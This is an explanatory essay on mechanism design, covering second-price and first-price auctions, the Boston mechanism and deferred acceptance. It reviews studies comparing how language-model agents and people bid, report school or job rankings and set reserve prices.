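# Whether AI agents behave differently from people in auctions, matching systems and markets designed for people

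## What auctions and matching rules assume about the people who use them

Mechanism design is the branch of economics concerned with writing the rules of institutions such as auctions, school-assignment systems, voting procedures and marketplaces. A mechanism is a set of rules that turns participants' reports or actions into an outcome and, often, payments. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (Li, 2024) recounts how economists began applying the subject in the 1990s, when they designed auctions for radio spectrum and reformed the clearinghouse that matches graduates of American medical schools to their first jobs. Later applications included school places, electricity generation and the swapping of donated goods between food banks. The participants in all of these were people, acting for themselves or for an employer.

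Software agents have begun to take people's place in auctions, matching systems and markets. An agent acts in one of these mechanisms for a person or firm, called its principal. The newest agents run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and can follow instructions in ordinary language. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues report in *The Coasean Singularity?* that such agents already shop, negotiate and search for products, though imperfectly. Whether a rule written for people still works when agents take part depends on the assumptions about people it was built on.

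### Values, bids and truthful reports

Leonid Hurwicz, a founder of mechanism design, pictured a mechanism as a row of consoles. Each participant sets the dials on one console, and the settings together determine who gets what. In the modern definition, messages take the place of dial settings. Novikov's survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) defines a mechanism as a set of possible messages for each participant and a function that assigns an outcome to every combination of messages.

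What makes design difficult is that participants know things the designer does not. In an auction, the hidden fact is each bidder's private value, the most that bidder would pay for the item. Write θᵢ for what participant i privately knows, θ₋ᵢ for the reports of everyone else, and uᵢ for how much i likes an outcome. If the only message is a report of θᵢ, the mechanism is strategy-proof when

uᵢ(g(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ), θᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(g(θ′ᵢ, θ₋ᵢ), θᵢ)

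for every participant, every false report θ′ᵢ and every combination of reports from the others. The left side is the result of telling the truth and the right side the result of a lie. An action that is at least as good as any other, whatever the other participants do, is a dominant strategy, so a strategy-proof mechanism is one in which reporting one's true preferences is a dominant strategy.

The standard example is the second-price auction, a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If three bidders value a painting at $10, $8 and $5, and each bids that value, the $10 bidder wins, pays $8 and gains $2.

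If the $8 bidder overbids at $11, they win, pay $10 for a painting worth $8 to them, and lose $2. An overbid of $9 would still have lost, leaving that bidder no better or worse off, but it would have raised the winner's price from $8 to $9. If the $10 bidder instead underbids at $7, the painting goes to the $8 bidder, and the $10 bidder misses out on a gain of $2. An underbid of $9 would still have won at the same price of $8, because a bidder's own bid determines only whether they win, not the price they pay.

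Varian (1995), in *Economic Mechanism Design for Computerized Agents*, gives the general argument for bidding one's true value when the winner pays the second-highest bid. With two bidders, the first bidder's expected payoff is the probability that b₁ exceeds b₂, multiplied by (v₁ − b₂), where b is a bid and v is a value. The bidder wants to win whenever v₁ − b₂ is positive and lose whenever it is negative, and a bid of v₁ does both. The bidder therefore doesn't need to guess what the rival will bid.

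In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. Bidders who bid their full value gain nothing even if they win, so everyone bids lower, and how much lower depends on how much lower the others bid. Theorists look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no participant can gain by changing only their own. Suppose n bidders care only about expected gain, and their values are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. In equilibrium, each bids (n−1)/n times their value.

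If all the rivals follow the formula, a bid of b beats any one rival whose value is below nb/(n−1), and it beats all n−1 of them with probability (nb/(n−1))ⁿ⁻¹. The expected gain is (v − b) times that probability. It peaks where (n−1)(v − b) = b, which gives the same formula, b = (n−1)v/n. The fraction doesn't depend on the scale of the range. With three bidders it is two thirds, so the bidders from the example would offer about $6.67, $5.33 and $3.33. With ten bidders it would be nine tenths.

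The painting still goes to the person who values it most, but only because every bidder knows how many rivals there are and how their values are distributed, and expects the rivals to have made the same calculation. Varian shows that one mistaken belief can change who wins. A bidder with a value of 2 who wrongly thinks the only rival's value is ½ will bid slightly above ½ and may lose to that rival, whose value is really 1.

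According to the revelation principle, a mechanism in which participants report their private information, and do best by reporting it truthfully, can under some conditions achieve whatever another mechanism achieves in equilibrium. The proof moves the participants' calculations into the rules. In the three-person first-price auction, for example, the auctioneer would collect the bidders' values, multiply each by two thirds, and treat the results as bids. If everyone else is honest, no bidder gains by lying about their value, because the rules already lower each bid by the amount the bidder would have chosen.

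### Two ways to fill a school

No money changes hands in school assignment. Families rank schools, and each school has a priority order over students, based on such things as siblings already enrolled, distance from home and a lottery number. The Boston mechanism, which that city used until the middle of the 2000s, works as follows:

1. Each school takes the students who ranked it first and gives them seats in priority order, until it runs out of seats or of students. These seats are final.
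2. Schools with seats left do the same with the students who ranked them second, then third, and so on down the lists.

Deferred acceptance, in the version where students propose, differs in when a seat becomes final:

1. Each student applies to their first choice. Each school holds its highest-priority applicants, up to its capacity, and rejects the rest.
2. Each rejected student applies to the next school on their list. Schools compare the newcomers with the students they are already holding, keep those with the highest priority, and reject the others.
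3. When no rejected student has a school left to try, every provisional seat becomes final.

In a simple example, three schools, X, Y and Z, have one seat each. Ana and Ben both prefer X, then Y, then Z; Cem prefers Y, then Z. Ben has priority over Ana at X, and Ana has priority over Cem at Y. Under the Boston mechanism with honest lists, Ben gets X and Cem gets Y in the first step. Ana's second choice, Y, is then full, so she ends up at Z. She would have got Y if she had listed it first. Under deferred acceptance, she gets Y with an honest list. X rejects her, she applies to Y, and she displaces Cem because she has priority over him there.

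Deferred acceptance is strategy-proof for the side that proposes, here the students, but the Boston mechanism is far from strategy-proof. In *Games of School Choice among Boston Students*, Ergin and Sönmez (2003) concluded that ranking schools truthfully is rarely in a student's best interest under the Boston mechanism. The city's school guide advised parents who wanted a better chance of their "first choice" to consider less popular schools. About 80 percent of students who applied in the first round got the school they listed first. Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues point out in *The Boston Public School Match* that this was not necessarily the school they wanted most.

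Some families knew how to rank schools strategically, and one parents' group circulated advice on finding a "safe" second choice. Other families made mistakes. *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues, 2006) identifies one that can be seen in the records without knowing families' true preferences. A school with more first-choice applicants than seats has no room for anyone who lists it second, so a family that puts two such schools at the top of its list wastes its second choice. Of 15,135 students, 2,910 (19 percent) did this, and 782 of those ended up with no assignment. Only 63 of the 782 would have got a school on their list by deleting the wasted choice, though this small number counts the harm from only one kind of error. The argument that the rule favoured families who knew how to rank strategically helped persuade the Boston School Committee,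 which voted in July 2005 to switch to deferred acceptance.

### Three relations between design and human limits

Classical mechanism design theory assumes that people's decisions are not limited by attention, memory, time or calculating power. Decision-making with these limits is called bounded rationality. Tireless, calculating machines therefore fit the theory better than people do, contrary to the common claim that it was built on bounded rationality and that such machines would undermine it.

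Textbook theory sets no limit on how well participants can reason. The first-price formula above assumes that bidders can calculate their best bids given how the others will bid, and the revelation principle assumes that participants find their best strategy in any mechanism, however complex. On Li's account, early theorists accepted this because they treated mechanisms as metaphors. The dials on Hurwicz's console stood for shopping and haggling, which people can do without recognising the abstract version. Varian noted in 1995 that critics had rightly attacked game theory for its "hyper-rational" picture of people, and suggested that the picture might suit software better.

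The metaphor became harmful once economists wrote rules for real participants to read. The medical match now uses a form of deferred acceptance that is in practice strategy-proof, and its organisers advise applicants to rank jobs in their true order. Li reports that 17 percent of applicants still said in a survey that they had submitted an untruthful list, and that 23 percent of recent applicants did so in an experiment with money at stake. In Hungary and Israel, some students ranked a degree programme without a scholarship above the same programme with one, which no sensible preference can explain.

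Findings like these led to the theory of simple mechanisms, which accepts that people's reasoning is limited and protects them from the consequences. In *Are Simple Mechanisms Optimal when Agents are Unsophisticated?*, Jiangtao Li and Dworczak (2020) classify these protections by the mental skill each makes unnecessary. Strategy-proof rules spare people the need to predict what others will do. Obviously strategy-proof rules, such as an auction in which the price climbs until one bidder remains, also spare them from reasoning case by case about moves they cannot see. A stricter class makes foresight unnecessary too. William Vickrey, who proposed the second-price auction in 1961, recommended it partly for its "considerable saving in mental strain". These rules spare people calculations without depending on their inability to do them, so a participant who calculates perfectly and bids their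 true value does no harm to a second-price auction.

Many working institutions depend on the limits of the people who use them, though this is usually not written into their rules. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no voting rule that can elect any of three or more candidates is strategy-proof unless it makes one voter a dictator, so elections rely on voters who cannot work out a lie that would help them or do not bother to. In the standard models, bargaining ends because people are impatient and have other things to do. Shahidi and colleagues point out that an agent's scarce resource is computing power, so it can start earlier, haggle with many sellers at once and hold out longer. They also point out that if tailoring a cover letter takes no effort, employers will be overwhelmed with letters.

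Auctions and matching rules also depend on identity, which for people has a physical basis. *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, a position paper by Gurney and Morstatter (2026), argues that an ordinary service contract ties together one lasting identity, a skill, a duty to perform and a claim to payment because these come together in people. Software can copy the skill without the other three.

So the common claim is true of institutions that rely on human limits in this way, but not of others. The dates support this. Novikov, who says he used language models to collect and organise his material, dates the Vickrey, Clarke and Groves mechanisms to between 1961 and 1973 and the revelation principle to between 1973 and 1979, and lists simplicity among the developments of the past twenty years. Theorists have since begun to use people's limits deliberately, and to state explicitly that their designs depend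 on them. Rubinstein (2021), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory*, analyses a design problem in which participants try to cheat using a procedure that starts from the truth. Li and Dworczak raise the possibility that a designer facing unsophisticated participants might do better with a complicated mechanism that confuses them.

People can break these assumptions without AI agents when enough money is at stake. In 1993 Ucom won an Australian satellite-television licence with a bid of A$212 million and then defaulted. Ucom had also made the next-highest bid, so the licence passed to it again. According to Varian, the company defaulted several more times and eventually paid A$117 million. Several British regions once used Boston-type rules to match medical graduates to posts, and all of them abandoned those rules after participants learned to game them. Human limits never guaranteed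 that people would not game the rules, and agents may make it easy for everybody to do what took Ucom effort.

### *Machina economicus*

*Economic reasoning and artificial intelligence* (Parkes and Wellman, 2015) argued that AI researchers are in effect trying to build a synthetic *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational actor of economic theory. Parkes and Wellman called the result *machina economicus*. If researchers come close enough to succeeding, economists' theories of how to design rules may fit machines better than they ever fitted people. The paper suggested that AIs in such an economy would interact through new rules quite different from those tailored to people.

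Shahidi and colleagues write that many labour markets and matching services could benefit from deferred acceptance, a rule that needs a full ranking from every participant. Most people won't rank thousands of jobs or flats, so platforms such as Upwork and Tinder use recommendations instead. An agent that could infer its principal's ranking from a plain-language description would make deferred acceptance feasible.

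"We don't claim that AI will ever be perfectly rational," Parkes told Harvard Magazine in *Harvard's David Parkes on artificial intelligence and economic reasoning*. His reason was that some problems will always be intractable. Li describes one from a spectrum auction that the US Federal Communications Commission completed in 2017. Checking whether a given set of television stations could stay on the air without interference meant colouring a graph of up to 3,000 nodes and 2.7 million edges. No known method solves such problems quickly in every case, and a faster computer can handle harder cases but must still guess at some. Parkes added that AI may depart from rationality in different ways from people. This matters more now than it did in 2015, since a language model learns from text that people wrote, and nobody programmed it to maximise a payoff in an auction.

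Li's own example is the sale of advertising space beside search results. These auctions once charged advertisers what they bid, and advertisers soon used robots to bid just enough to keep their place on the page. Bids rose and collapsed in a sawtooth pattern, and the constant revisions overloaded the search engines' systems. Charging the next-highest bid instead made bidding more stable. It did not make the auction strategy-proof, although Li notes that Google mistakenly told advertisers it did.

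The table sets each hidden reliance beside an institution that depends on it.

| Hidden reliance | Institution that depends on it | How the dependence works |
|---|---|---|
| A profitable lie is hard to work out | Elections with three or more candidates; the Boston mechanism | Reports stay truthful only while voters or families cannot find a better one |
| Time and attention are scarce | Bargaining over a price | Both sides want to be done with it, so they settle (Shahidi and colleagues) |
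| Applying takes effort | Hiring by written application | The trouble of writing a tailored letter keeps the pile short (Shahidi and colleagues) |
| One body has one identity | Online platforms that ban abusive users | A ban bites only if the same person cannot come back under another name (Shahidi and colleagues) |
| Nobody revises a bid all day long | First-price auctions for search advertising | Prices hold still only while bidders look away (Harvard Magazine) |
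| People keep their limit price in their heads | Private sales by haggling | A buyer who learns the seller's lowest acceptable price need offer no more (Varian) |
| Skill cannot be copied | Service contracts | Hiring the skill means hiring one particular provider, who owes the work and collects the fee (Gurney) |

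## How language-model agents bid and rank compared with people

Three studies have tested whether textbook theory describes machines better than people by giving language-model agents tasks that people had already done in economics laboratories. The agents bid in auctions, applied in matching markets and, as sellers, chose a minimum price. In the matching markets, the models usually told the truth more often than people when doing so was the best strategy. In the auctions, one model bid almost exactly as theory prescribes when it knew what the item was worth to it, three deviated from theory about as much as people do, and one deviated far more.

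### Seven auctions

Shah, Zhu and colleagues tested five models in the September 2026 revision of *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2024). GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash are large models that answer without extended reasoning. GPT-5-mini is a reasoning model, which uses extra computation to work through intermediate steps before answering, and Llama-3-8B is a small model. Each model bid only against copies of itself, usually three to an auction. Each bidder received the rules, a value for the item and an instruction to maximise expected profit, then wrote a short plan and named a bid. Most bidders had only one attempt, but this probably did not worsen their bids, since GPT-4o bid no better after 15 rounds with feedback.

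Two of the seven settings were first-price and second-price auctions with private values between $0 and $49. In three more, bidders' values were related because each was the sum of a shared part and a personal part, so a bidder with a high value could expect rivals to have high values too. One of these three was a sealed second-price auction, and the other two were clock auctions, in which the price rises step by step. In the last two settings, the item was worth the same to every bidder, but none of them knew how much.

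To compare such different auctions, Shah and colleagues measured how far the average bid was from the theoretical bid, as a percentage of the average theoretical bid:

score = 100 × E|b − b\*| / E[b\*]

Here b is the actual bid and b\* is the theoretical bid. b\* equals the bidder's value in a second-price auction with private values and the equilibrium bid in a first-price auction. With three bidders and values spread evenly between $0 and $49, the equilibrium first-price bid is two thirds of the value, or $16.33 on average. GPT-4o scored 27.6 in this setting, so its typical bid was about $4.50 away from the equilibrium bid.

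The human side of the comparison took more work because published experiments usually report summary figures, not individual bids. Shah and colleagues reconstructed plausible bids by multiplying each theoretical bid by a ratio close to 1, above 1 or below 1, and took the share of bidders in each group from the original studies. In a second-price auction experiment that Li published in 2017, for example, about half the bids followed the dominant strategy and about 40 percent were too high, which leaves about 10 percent too low. Shah's team set the size of the overbids so that the average bid was 1.08 times the value, as in the original data. They then varied these numbers 2,000 times, within the range the published figures allow, to see how much the human scores could change.

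Shah and colleagues use the rebuilt scores to compare the direction of errors and the order of difficulty, but warn against relying on the size of the scores. For example, people's score in first-price auctions is 24.8, based on their bidding essentially their full value. Bidding full value would score 25 with five bidders, where the equilibrium bid is four fifths of the value, but 50 with three. The human score therefore seems to describe auctions with five bidders, while the models bid in groups of three.

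The table gives the scores that Shah and colleagues report, ordered from the hardest setting for people to the easiest. A dash marks settings with eight or fewer usable bids.

| Setting | People | GPT-4o | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5-mini | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price, common value | 47.6 | 60.0 | 54.1 | 59.5 | 30.2 | 53.7 |
| First-price, private values | 24.8 | 27.6 | 24.1 | 27.1 | 0.1 | 38.2 |
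| Second-price, common value | 18.2 | 40.6 | 27.2 | 30.9 | 14.8 | 32.3 |
| Second-price, related values | 9.3 | 10.7 | 9.6 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 53.1 |
| Clock, rivals' exits hidden | 5.8 | 0.5 | – | 1.3 | – | – |
| Second-price, private values | 5.6 | 8.7 | 9.7 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 54.9 |
| Clock, rivals' exits shown | 3.5 | 0.8 | 5.7 | – | – | – |

People who get a second-price auction wrong usually bid too much. In the experiment behind the private-value benchmark, 67 percent of bids were above the bidder's value, 27 percent were at it and 6 percent were below. Most of the models more often bid too little. Among bids that missed the value by more than 2 percent, 81 percent of GPT-4o's were too low, as were 94 percent of Llama's and all of Gemini's. Only Claude 3.5 Haiku usually overbid. In first-price auctions, people and the three large non-reasoning models all lowered their bids too little, so they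 bid above the equilibrium.

The direction of bidding errors matters to a seller even when their size does not change. In the sealed auction with related values, people and GPT-4o were similarly accurate on average, scoring 9.3 and 10.7, but 80 percent of people's errors were overbids and 92 percent of GPT-4o's were underbids. As in the painting example, a losing overbid can raise the price the winner pays, and a losing underbid can lower it. A seller who moved from human bidders to GPT-4o would therefore probably earn less under the same auction rule.

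The models resembled people most closely in which auctions were hardest for them. Shah and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs of settings that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. The five settings without a common value form ten pairs, and GPT-4o's ranking matched the human one on eight of them, for a tau of 0.60. Claude and Gemini each scored 0.67 over the four settings in which they made enough bids. Llama's ranking was the exact reverse of the human one over the three settings it could complete.

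These figures are fairly weak evidence, because a random ranking of the five settings would score 0.60 or higher about 12 percent of the time (14 of the 120 possible orders). Random noise in the bids does not explain GPT-4o's tau, however, which stayed above zero every time the researchers resampled its bids and the human benchmark. The comparison between first-price and second-price auctions is more convincing. In every resample, all three large non-reasoning models did worse in the first-price auction than in the second-price auction, by a factor of 2.5 to 9, compared with 4.4 for people.

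GPT-5-mini made almost no errors, so there was little to rank. In the private-value first-price auction, its bids were off by about a cent on average. In the clock auctions, it wrote out the dominant strategy instead of going through the price steps, so the researchers recorded no bids.

In this auction, the accuracy of GPT-5-mini's bids mostly doesn't depend on facing copies of itself, although in general an equilibrium bid is only guaranteed to be best when everyone else plays the equilibrium too. If both rivals bid some other fixed fraction k of their values, a bid of b beats them with a probability proportional to (b/k)². Changing k scales the expected gain from every bid by the same factor, so the best bid is still two thirds of the bidder's value, provided rivals bid at least that fraction. GPT-5-mini's bids would therefore also do well against people who bid more than two thirds of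 their values.

### The winner's curse

Shah and colleagues also ran common-value auctions, in which the item is worth much the same to every bidder but no bidder knows exactly how much. Drilling rights are a familiar example, since each company has only its own estimate of how much oil is in the ground. The researchers drew the item's value from between $20 and $29, and gave each bidder an estimate that could be up to $20 too high or too low.

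Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of several tends to be too high. With n bidders and errors spread evenly between −ε and ε, the largest error averages ε(n − 1)/(n + 1). Here ε is $20, so the highest of four estimates is on average $12 above the true value, and the highest of seven is $15 above it. The bidder with the highest estimate usually makes the highest bid, so winning is a sign that the bidder's estimate was too high. Bidders who ignore this pay too much, which economists call the winner's curse. To avoid it, bidders have to consider what the item would be worth if they won, and lower their bids accordingly.

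GPT-4o did not lower its bids enough. In first-price auctions, its winners lost $2.54 on average with four bidders and $5.55 with seven. About a quarter of the winners made a profit with four bidders, and none did with seven. Shah and colleagues compare these results with a human experiment that John Kagel and Dan Levin published in 1986, in which losses grew similarly, from about $1.68 with four bidders to $3.68 with seven. The models knew that the item was worth at most $29, which should have helped, because a bidder with an estimate of $40 could tell that the estimate was at least $11 too high.

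The winner's curse is milder in a second-price auction because the winner pays the second-highest bid, which is usually based on a less optimistic estimate. GPT-4o's winners made $1.30 on average with four bidders and roughly broke even with five, but lost about $2.80 with six or seven. All five models, like people, were further from theory in first-price auctions than in second-price ones. Most of these scores are based on only about 30 auctions per model, and Shah and colleagues had no uncertainty range for the human figures, so the finding that first-price auctions were further from theory is more reliable than the size of the difference.

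Even GPT-5-mini, which was almost perfect with private values, scored 30.2 in the first-price common-value auction. With a common value, bidders must infer what winning would imply about the item's value. Classical theory assumes that they do this correctly, but GPT-5-mini's accuracy elsewhere is no reason to assume that it does.

### Accuracy and resemblance to people

Shah and colleagues wanted to know whether models could stand in for people in tests of new auctions. Their GPT-4o experiments cost less than $400, while a comparable study with human bidders costs about $15,000. For this purpose, a model should make the same mistakes as people. GPT-5-mini is a poor substitute because, when bidders have private values, it makes too few mistakes to show which auctions people would find difficult. Llama makes many mistakes, but not where people make them. Shah and colleagues recommend using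 several models to rank candidate designs and then testing the best ones on people, because only people can show the size and direction of the errors.

By contrast, a designer whose auction will be used by agents needs to know how the model itself behaves. For this designer, bids that match theory are desirable even if no person would have made them. A newer model may therefore bid better but be a less accurate stand-in for people. Evidence that models resemble people is also of limited use for predicting how agents will behave in real markets. For example, GPT-4o and people both find first-price auctions harder, but this is little help in predicting the behaviour of an agent running on a model that finds neither auction hard.

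Matching markets offer a simpler measure of behaviour than auctions, because an applicant's list either is the true ranking or isn't.

### Five ways to match applicants with places

Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, placed GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in markets with five applicants and five places. Each applicant agent received its own true ranking and everyone else's, read the rules and submitted a list. The researchers gave the agents all this information to make a profitable lie as easy as possible to find. They used five sets of rankings and three descriptions of the market, and ran each combination 100 times with each model, for 3,000 runs of each mechanism.

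The five mechanisms included deferred acceptance, the Boston mechanism and random serial dictatorship, in which applicants choose in a random order and each takes their favorite of the remaining places. The other two are meant to fix a weakness of deferred acceptance, which can leave applicants wishing they could swap places with each other.

Suppose three schools have one seat each. Dana ranks them Y, X, Z, while Eli and Fay both rank them X, Y, Z. School X gives priority to Dana, then Fay, then Eli. School Y gives priority to Eli, then Dana, then Fay. Under deferred acceptance, X first holds Fay and rejects Eli. Eli then applies to Y and displaces Dana, Dana applies to X and displaces Fay, and Fay ends up at Z. Dana has X and Eli has Y, though each would prefer the other's school. If Fay had not applied to X, Dana and Eli would both have their first choices, and Fay would still be at Z.

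Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance finds applications like Fay's, removes them and runs the procedure again. Without Fay's application to X, Dana gets Y, Eli gets X and Fay still gets Z. This improves the match but overrides Fay's priority over Eli at X. The rule is also not strategy-proof, because applicants can sometimes gain by lying.

Top trading cycles is a strategy-proof mechanism that reaches the same result in a different way. Each student points to their favourite school, and each school points to its highest-priority student. Dana points to Y, Y points to Eli, Eli points to X and X points to Dana, forming a cycle. Each student in a cycle gets the school they pointed to, and the remaining students repeat the process.

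Hoshino and colleagues compared their agents with the people in an experiment by Claudia Cerrone, Yoan Hermstrüwer and Onur Kesten, using its instructions for the two versions of deferred acceptance. In the two sets of rankings chosen for the comparison, about 55 percent of people reported their preferences truthfully under ordinary deferred acceptance and about 70 percent under the efficiency-adjusted version. For the models, the figures were 95 and 87 percent.

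People were more truthful under the efficiency-adjusted rule, where lying can pay, than under the rule where it never does. The models did the opposite, as theory would predict. But they were not less truthful than people under the efficiency-adjusted rule, although Hoshino and colleagues had expected them to be because they would spot the profitable lies.

The lies also suggest that the models had little strategic skill under the efficiency-adjusted rule. Few agents that misreported got a better place than they would have if everyone had been honest, and many got a worse one. This was true even for sets of rankings that allowed a profitable lie. The agents may have misunderstood the rules or tried to be too clever, but the experiment could not show which.

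Under the Boston mechanism, by contrast, agents misreported often, and those that did tended to get a better place than they would have if everybody had been honest. People also avoid the truth under this mechanism, but in an experiment by Clayton Featherstone and Muriel Niederle they often failed to find the lie that would have helped them most. The agents' gains left other applicants worse off. These gains don't prove that each agent found its best possible list, because the comparison is with a market in which everybody is honest. The relevant comparison is with how a truthful list would have done against the lists the others actually submitted. Still, the results count against the Boston mechanism, because agents seem less likely than the families in Boston to waste a choice and more likely to find a lie that helps them.

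The models' behavior fit the theory least well under top trading cycles. Although lying can never help under this rule, Gemini's rate of truthful reporting was mostly between 70 and 90 percent, lower than under the efficiency-adjusted rule. GPT-5.2 was usually more truthful under top trading cycles than under the efficiency-adjusted rule, but less truthful than under ordinary deferred acceptance. People reported truthfully in 87 to 96 percent of cases in one earlier experiment with top trading cycles and in 56 to 72 percent in another, so the models had no clear advantage. Under random serial dictatorship, the models were truthful 99 to 100 percent of the time, compared with 40 to 60 percent for people in experiments with different instructions. Hoshino and colleagues suggest that the models, like people, struggle with complicated procedures, which would explain why two strategy-proof rules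 produced such different results.

Top trading cycles should always produce an outcome that no group of applicants could improve by trading places, but because of the dishonest lists, fewer than half of the runs did so in some combinations. Having a mechanism was still generally better than having none. When the agents negotiated in ordinary language with randomly chosen partners, at most 60 percent of runs in any combination ended in a stable match, in which no applicant and place would both prefer each other to what they had. Under deferred acceptance, at least 86 percent of runs did in every combination.

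That lowest figure came from markets described as job markets. The three descriptions differed only in whether they called the participants job seekers and companies, students and high schools, or parents and nurseries. The rankings and rules were identical, so in theory the best list was too. Truthfulness was nevertheless lower with the job-market wording, especially for GPT-5.2, which misreported more under deferred acceptance, its efficiency-adjusted version and top trading cycles. An agent's honesty can therefore depend on what the designer calls the participants, even though strategy-proofness depends only on the rules. Models may associate job-market wording with text in which applicants behave tactically, though the experiment did not test this.

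### A seller's minimum price

The third comparison, *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha, 2025), studied sellers rather than bidders. Before a second-price auction, each seller chose a reserve price, the lowest price they would accept. The human data came from earlier experiments in which 40 people did this for 60 rounds. For each of three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet), the researchers created 40 agents, each with the age, gender and field of study of a real participant.

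In every round, the seller set a reserve between 0 and 100 and faced one, four, seven or ten simulated bidders. The item sold if the highest bid reached the reserve. The buyer then paid the second-highest bid or the reserve, whichever was higher. The models earned slightly more than people and varied their prices much less:

| Seller | Average profit per round | Average reserve | Standard deviation of reserve |
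|---|---|---|---|
| People | 32.8 | 27.3 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4o | 33.0 | 16.1 | 11.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.1 | 18.2 | 7.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 34.5 | 23.4 | 8.4 |

The reserve prices suggest that the models don't "optimize effectively", contrary to Feng and colleagues' conclusion. Raising the reserve changes the result only when it leaves exactly one bidder willing to pay it, or when it drives away the last such bidder. Let F(r) be the probability that a bidder's value is below r, and f(r) the density of values at r. The best reserve balances the extra money from a bidder who still buys against the sale lost when the highest value is only just r, which gives 1 − F(r) = r·f(r). This equation doesn't include the number of bidders, so that number affects how often the reserve matters but not what the best reserve is.

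Feng and colleagues drew the bidders' values from one of two distributions. In one, F(v) = (v/100)^(1/3), so most values are low, and the best reserve is about 42. In the other, F(v) = (v/100)³, so most values are high, and the best reserve is about 63. On average, people set their reserves well below either figure, and the models set theirs even lower.

The models earned more mainly because they avoided extreme reserve prices. Some people set reserves as high as 100, which almost guarantees no sale, while no model went above 80. When there are several bidders, the second-highest bid usually decides the price, so a low reserve loses little revenue. With a single bidder, there is no second bid and the reserve sets the price, but GPT-4o's average reserve was only 2. If most values are low, a reserve of 2 earns about 1.5 on average and a reserve of 42 earns about 10.5.

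People set higher reserve prices as the number of bidders rose, averaging nearly 40 with ten bidders, although in theory the number of bidders should not matter. The models also set higher reserves with four bidders than with one, but beyond that their reserves stayed between about 20 and 26. The models' reserves were therefore closer to theory than people's in how little they changed as more bidders were added, but the prices themselves were further from the theoretical one.

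Feng and colleagues then tried to make the models behave more like people. Telling an agent to seek risk raised its reserve prices, while telling it to avoid risk hardly changed them, which suggests that the models were already risk-averse. Showing an agent the first 30 rounds of a real person's choices and asking it to continue in the same way had a larger effect, halving the statistical distance between the agent's prices and the person's from about 0.62 to 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers instead asked agents to maximise profit and explained the theory to them, those that had seen a person's choices still moved towards that person's habits. An agent that learns from the past decisions of the person it acts for may therefore copy bad decisions even when it has been given the right theory. None of these methods reproduced the full variety of human prices, which matters when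 many sellers use the same model.

### Calculation or recall

A language model can bid well in a laboratory auction by working out the best bid or by recognising the problem from its training text. Many textbooks give the rule that a bidder in a first-price auction with three participants should offer two thirds of what the item is worth to them. Hoshino and colleagues found signs of recognition in the agents' written reasoning, where some named the mechanism and its dominant strategy although the instructions had mentioned neither. Shah and colleagues described their auctions in the standard language of economics experiments, with values that are "randomly drawn" and "equally likely", which may also have made the auctions easier to recognise.

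Several of the results would make sense if the models were recognizing problems they had read about. GPT-5-mini was nearly perfect where the answer is a short formula and much less accurate in common-value auctions, where it is not. The models were most truthful under mechanisms whose best strategy is easy to state. Recognition should also depend on how a problem is worded, and wording did matter in the job market. The evidence is only suggestive, since common-value auctions and top trading cycles are also harder to reason about. A better test would keep the incentives the same and describe the rules in unfamiliar terms, or use values that are not evenly spread, so that the familiar fraction of a bidder's value is the wrong bid.

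For a designer, agents that recall the best strategy can be as good as agents that calculate it. A second-price auction works equally well whether bidders understand why honest bidding is best or have only read that it is. Hoshino and colleagues suggest that organisers should publish explanations of their mechanisms so that future models will learn from them. In a new or altered mechanism, however, a model relying on recall might follow advice that doesn't apply. A model could also learn a mistaken explanation, such as Google's advice to advertisers, as easily as a correct one.

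All three studies also gave the agents a much easier task than real markets would. The auctions usually had three bidders and the matching markets five applicants, so an agent could consider every competitor. The experimenters told each bidder what the item was worth to it and gave each applicant a complete preference ranking. Economists use such induced values with people too, because they need to know what a bidder values to identify mistaken bids. But an agent acting for a real principal first has to find out what that principal wants. These experiments would count an agent as successful if it truthfully submitted the ranking it was given, but an agent representing a family could report its ranking just as truthfully and still fail them if it had misunderstood their preferences.

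None of the models was released in 2026. Most of the auction results come from models released in 2024 and early 2025, and the results for GPT-5-mini, released in August 2025, are based on fewer than 90 bids in each private-value setting. GPT-5.2 is newer, but Hoshino and colleagues ran it with its reasoning switched off. If later reasoning models bid as GPT-5-mini did, underbidding in second-price auctions should be among the first of these findings to disappear. Manipulation of the Boston mechanism should become more common, because agents that calculate better are better at finding when and how to benefit from misreporting their preferences.

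## Whether simpler rules help machines as they help people

People bid closer to their true values when a price rises step by step than when they submit a sealed bid, even if the winner pays the same amount either way. Much of the practical case for simple rules rests on results like this. These results apply to AI agents only if a rising price also helps language models bid closer to their true values, and only while models need that help.

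### What makes a strategy obvious

In theory, choosing when to leave a clock auction is the same decision as choosing a sealed bid in a second-price auction. In *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, Li (2017) attributed people's different behaviour in the two auctions to what a bidder has to imagine when deciding. Suppose a vase is worth $10 to one bidder, and the clock is about to move from $8 to $9. Leaving now brings $0. Staying, with a plan to leave at $10, brings a profit if every rival leaves first and $0 otherwise. The worst result of staying is as good as the best result of leaving, so the bidder can decide without thinking about the rivals. Once the clock reaches $10, staying can no longer bring a profit, and the same comparison favours leaving.

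Suppose the same person now chooses between sealed bids of $10 and $11. The $10 bid is better because, as in the painting example, an overbid changes the bidder's own result only by winning at a loss. The range of possible results doesn't show this. The worst result of bidding $10 is to lose and gain nothing, while the best result of bidding $11 is to win when the rivals bid almost nothing, for a profit of nearly $10. To see that $10 is better, the bidder has to hold the rivals' bids fixed and compare the two choices case by case.

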